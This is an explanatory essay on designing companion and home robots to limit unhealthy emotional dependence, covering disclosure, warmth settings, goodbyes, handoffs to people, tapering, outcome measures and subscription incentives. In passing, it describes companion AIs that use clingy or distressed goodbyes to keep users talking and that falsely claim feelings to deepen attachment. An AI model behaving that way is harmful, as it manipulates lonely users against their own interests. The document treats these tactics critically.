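People seldom forget that they are talking to a machine. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed policy issues with a chatbot. Some saw a label saying it was AI, others saw a notice that it was there to persuade them, and a control group saw neither. Even in the control group, 98 percent knew afterwards that they had talked to an AI. The notice about persuasion reduced the chatbot's influence, although about a fifth of those who saw it could not recall it at the end. A robot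 that promotes a story pack would therefore do better to tell its owner who profits from the sale than to remind her that it is a robot.

Reminding lonely people that a chatbot isn't human may also hurt them. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, argue this in a February 2026 opinion paper, which UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises. They point out that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, and that confiding deepens attachment. A reminder could therefore strengthen the bond. It could also make an isolated person feel more alone, because her only source of support is not a person. The researchers fear that in extreme cases this could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

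Neither their warning nor the laws they criticise have been tested. They call for research into how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best (Michigan State University, 2026). There is good evidence that most adults already know they are not talking to a human, but none yet that reminding them makes them less dependent. The harm to lonely users is plausible, but nobody has measured how common or how serious it is.

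Preventing a robot from making false claims may help more than correcting them afterwards. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a warmer chatbot that sometimes claimed to have feelings strengthened participants' belief that AI is really conscious by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. A single conversation had no such effect. If a robot says "I missed you" every evening and "I am not a person" every three hours, its owner hears a personal message contradicted by an impersonal one.

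### User control of warmth and initiative

A maker could let users choose how warmly the robot talks, what it remembers and when it may speak first. A cooler manner might do less for users' mood. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warmer chatbots lifted people's mood by about 2.5 points more per conversation than colder ones, though this advantage shrank over the month. People rated both equally helpful, and found the colder ones slightly more engaging with each session.

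The researchers also measured 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models tended to be warmer. The typical 2025 model was already fairly close to the moderate warmth that produced the most attachment in their trial. A robot maker that leaves such a model on its default setting may therefore produce a lot of attachment without choosing to.

A robot that shows little warmth may not be very comforting when a user feels low. Knowledge at Wharton describes experiments in which 15 minutes with a helpful but unempathetic chatbot reduced loneliness a little, while a friendly and empathetic one reduced it about as much as talking to a person did. These effects were immediate, but in Kirk and colleagues' trial a month of warmth brought no lasting benefit. A user may still reasonably want the comfort, which is a reason to let her adjust the robot's warmth instead of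 fixing it at a low level.

People will usually choose the setting in their first week, when warmth is most appealing, so the robot should offer the choice again after a month or so. It could also ask at what hours, if any, it may start a conversation. A withdrawn man, for example, might want it to speak first at breakfast.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, recommends letting users control what the system remembers, because users differ in what they want it to keep. This is good for privacy, but it may do little to reduce dependence. When Kirk and colleagues gave chatbots access to earlier conversations, users saw the chatbots as slightly more like friends, but the users' well-being and most signs of attachment hardly changed.

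### Goodbyes and time limits

Under the same design proposals for teenagers, conversations would end naturally and the system would not show jealousy, neediness or distress when the user leaves. A home robot would therefore say a short goodbye, go silent, and not start another conversation until a time the user has agreed to. In companion app experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, people who got a plain goodbye left within seconds, which supports this approach.

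A goodbye can also be too cold. At the end of Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44 percent did. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8 percent felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 percent for the other versions. A robot could say "Good night, Anna, sleep well," which is friendly and gives Anna no reason to stay up.

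Time limits have less evidence behind them. The heavy users who fared worse in Fang and colleagues' trial had chosen how long to talk, so their results don't establish that the extra time caused the harm. A fixed limit makes sense for a child whose parents set it. But a robot that falls silent after its daily hour could be cruel to a widow awake at three in the morning, and it would overrule an adult's decision. She could instead set her own limit during the day and cancel it with a word. The maker should not sell her extra time once she reaches the limit, because it would then profit when the protection fails.

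### Handing the user on to other people

Encouraging a user to spend time with other people instead of a robot makes sense only if people are better company, and one experiment suggests they are. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that first-semester students who texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day for two weeks became about 9 percent less lonely. Those who messaged a chatbot became about 2 percent less lonely, the same as students who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The study's lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that a chatbot never lets people give something back. But *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that the student pairs had briefly met in person first, which may have helped them.

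Meng and colleagues, who found that autistic children made more social progress after giving up the robot Qrobot, propose several ways for a robot to pass a child on to people:

- Games need a parent or sibling to take a turn, so the child cannot finish them alone with the robot.
- Each activity ends with a task that involves a person, such as asking someone how they feel today.
- The robot starts a calming routine, such as slow breathing, and a parent soon takes over.
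- A weekly message asks the parents whether the child has used a skill with a person.

The researchers could not modify Qrobot, a commercial product, so they tested none of these proposals. The proposals would take up parents' time, which is a drawback because many families buy a robot partly to keep a child busy while they cook.

Other researchers have built robots that get family members talking to each other. *Social robots as conversational catalysts* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment, in which parents and children from 71 families read stories together over six sessions with a robot beside them. The robot only listened in one group, joined in with a fixed strategy in the second, and switched between strategies in the third. Parents and children had better conversations when the robot took part. Families whose parents were not native English speakers gained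 more from the switching robot, while those with native-speaking parents gained more from the fixed one.

The researchers recorded how long each person talked and how often they took turns, which are direct measures of human contact. But they compared active robots with a quiet one, so the experiment cannot show whether either is better than a robot that chats with the child alone, or than no robot. They also measured conversation only while the robot was there. If the parent and child went back to reading in silence once it had gone, the robot had little lasting effect.

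Smaller studies suggest the same. *Toward Family-Robot Interactions* (2024) describes a storytelling robot that spent three to six weeks with each of 12 families and gave them a sense of togetherness, although a person operated it remotely. *Designing Robots to Support Parent-Child Connections* (2026) comes closest to a test against an ordinary companion design. It compared families playing with a robot together to children playing with it alone, and found more talk and physical activity in the families. However, the study measured engagement, not dependence.

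*Attachment to robots and therapeutic efficiency in mental health* argues that a robot that brings people together requires less attachment from its user than one that coaches someone for months to change a habit. Emotional displays can still be useful in such a robot. In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team*, groups of three people played a game with a robot. They talked more, mostly to each other, when it made "vulnerable" remarks than when it spoke neutrally or stayed silent. A designer can use this honestly by having the robot admit real mistakes. If it said its feelings were hurt, it would be deceiving people to get them talking.

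A robot can direct someone who lives alone towards human company simply by offering to ring a friend, though this works badly if nobody answers. Telling a man with no living relatives to call his family will only remind him of what he lacks. The robot needs to suggest something else that is available where he lives, such as a lunch club or a volunteer visitor.

### Planned tapering

Meng and colleagues also suggest that a robot for autistic children should gradually play a smaller role. It could talk less, shorten its sessions, or pause so that the child turns to a person for help. A family can plan at the start how to phase the robot out, for example by agreeing to move from daily lessons to weekend ones once the child can greet visitors.

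Nobody has tested gradual tapering of a home robot against sudden withdrawal or continued use. Use can taper by itself when a robot has a specific task, as it did in the Luka families, whose children used their reading robot less once they could read. A companion robot for a housebound woman of 90 has no such end point. Withdrawing her evening conversations on a schedule, with nothing to replace them, could do more harm than the dependence it is meant to prevent. Tapering also conflicts with autonomy unless the user, or a child's parents, agreed to it and can stop it.

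### What to measure instead of minutes

Makers need measures of success other than time spent with a robot or even enjoyment of it, because both can mislead them. *Developing autonomous behaviors for a consumer robot to hang out near people*, an industry study on Amazon's science site, judged a robot's new behaviour better than an earlier method because the robot was near household members more. That is a sensible engineering test, but it doesn't measure whether people wanted the robot nearby.

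A robot maker that relies on satisfaction ratings could miss harm to its users, because people can enjoy something that leaves them worse off. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, by Fréget, Reshef and Senik, reports a French experiment with 12,365 adults. One group was asked to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Those who talked to AI found it pleasant, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, but compared with the control group they became lonelier and less satisfied with life, ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. The experiment is only indirect evidence about home robots, because the AI had no body and participants used it at the researchers' request.

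Four measures would come closer to what matters:

| Measure | Possible question or test | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Human contact | On how many days last week did you have a proper conversation with someone? | Illness or a bereavement can change the answer |
| The user's own goals | Have you done what you wanted the robot to help you do? | The maker may steer people towards easy goals |
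| Well-being without the robot | How were your sleep, mood and company while it was away? | A few sad days may show only attachment |
| Ease of stopping | How long does the robot keep talking after a goodbye? | It may fall silent and start again soon afterwards |

A study's result can depend on how it measures loneliness. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Heavier chatbot use predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but not on a broader measure of social connection. A robot maker could report whichever measure looked better, so it should publish its choice before collecting data. Meng and colleagues likewise want researchers who claim that a robot builds social skills to register in advance that their main outcome is how users interact with other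 people.

### How to collect the measures without constant surveillance

An outside auditor can test how easy it is to end a conversation with a robot without entering anyone's home. The auditor can buy several robots, say goodbye to them in many different ways, time how long they keep talking, and count how often they start talking again within the hour. The auditor should repeat the test after major software updates, which can change how a robot says goodbye.

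A few survey questions, asked perhaps four times a year, are enough to track owners' human contact and personal goals. *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget et al., 2026), a trial registration, describes a plan to study real-life interactions through a large survey, which needs no microphones in people's homes. An auditor should choose the sample and hold the answers, because owners may be reluctant to tell a company that its product has made them lonelier.

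To measure well-being without the robot, an auditor could ask 400 volunteers to put theirs away for two weeks, half in May and half in June. In May, the auditor would compare those without a robot to those still using one. The second week would be more informative than the first, when people are still adjusting. Anyone could take the robot back at any time, and nobody should lose medicine reminders or an emergency alarm. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, sadness at parting rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, so asking about it just before the break would exaggerate the problem.

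Some questions are embarrassing, such as "Have you tried to use the robot less and failed?" Survey researchers have a method for these called randomised response. Each owner secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but the auditor can still estimate the true share of owners, *p*, because

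share answering "yes" = 0.5*p* + 0.25

If 30 percent say "yes", *p* is 10 percent. Protecting privacy this way makes the estimate less precise. With 400 owners the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way, and with 4,000 it is about 3. Large makers could easily survey 4,000 owners, while small ones might have to share a survey.

### The HRI Value Compass

A design team first has to identify the problems its robot might cause. The HRI Value Compass, a free web tool also available on paper, is meant to help with this. To build it, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, searched for research published from 2006 to 2023 on social robots in healthcare, education and homes. They narrowed 734 records to 43 papers, sorted 235 passages from those papers into topics, and asked six experts in the philosophy and ethics of technology to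 criticise the list. The final version has 26 topics under eight values: agency, connectedness, privacy, autonomy, equity, dignity, virtue and welfare.

A team starts by describing who will use the robot, where, for how long and why. It then works through the topics, each with a definition, questions and links to research, and ends with an overview of its answers. If the robot is for a widower, the team would consider it under the topic of connectedness both as a "social enabler", which might help him call his daughter, and as a "social substitute", which might lead her to visit less because she knows he has company. The tool gives no guidance on which effect will be stronger or what to do about it.

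In a pilot study, 20 people with experience in human-robot interaction, half of them bachelor's or master's students, each used the tool on two invented cases, which took 70 minutes on average. They agreed that it made them think about things they had not considered (4.1 out of 5), but were lukewarm about using it again (2.9). Its usability score of 68 out of 100 was about average for digital tools, and several people found it long and repetitive. Another 26 people signed up but did not finish, so the scores may be too high. The study had no comparison group and did not test whether anyone designed a better robot as a result.

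The HRI Value Compass lists attachment as a risk to autonomy. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale write that excessive attachment is always undesirable because the robot is artificial. This is a weak reason, since it would also count against attachment to teddy bears. The tool's *Autonomy* page more helpfully says the main issue is attachment strong enough to displace or distort human relationships, and accepts that attachment is hard to prevent even when users know exactly what the robot is. It gives no threshold for when attachment becomes that strong.

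### Would a maker paid by subscription do any of this?

A company that charges a monthly subscription has some reason to adopt the milder measures. Clingy goodbyes made people in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments want to quit, and the extra appeal of warm chatbots faded within weeks, so a useful robot may keep subscribers longer than a needy one. But a month with a warmer chatbot increased people's desire for future AI companionship by about 6 points out of 100, which a company could profit from.

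Such a company would be harder to persuade to adopt handoffs and tapering, because families may cancel their subscriptions if these methods succeed. If tapering led a family to cancel Miko 3's $14.99 monthly subscription after one year instead of two, the maker would lose about $180. The company could also argue, with some justification, that the science is unsettled. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, researchers are still trying to identify which features of AI companions might cause the harm.

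Other ways of paying would change these incentives, though nobody seems to have compared how robots behave under each. If families paid once, the maker would have less reason to prolong conversations. It would also have no steady income to keep its servers running, so the price could include several years of service.

A fixed-term rental would suit a robot with a definite job, such as guiding six months of exercises after an operation. The maker would then lose no money by tapering the robot's help, and could rent the robot to someone else afterward. But if the contract let families buy the robot at the end, the maker would again profit when a child was too attached to return it.

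A health service or local council could base part of the maker's payment on results, such as whether users reach their own goals or see more people. The payer would need a comparison group, because some lonely people recover without a robot, and would have to prevent makers from choosing only the customers who are easiest to help. Users would also need to be free to change their goals without reducing the maker's payment, or the robot might start pressuring them to meet the targets the maker is paid for.
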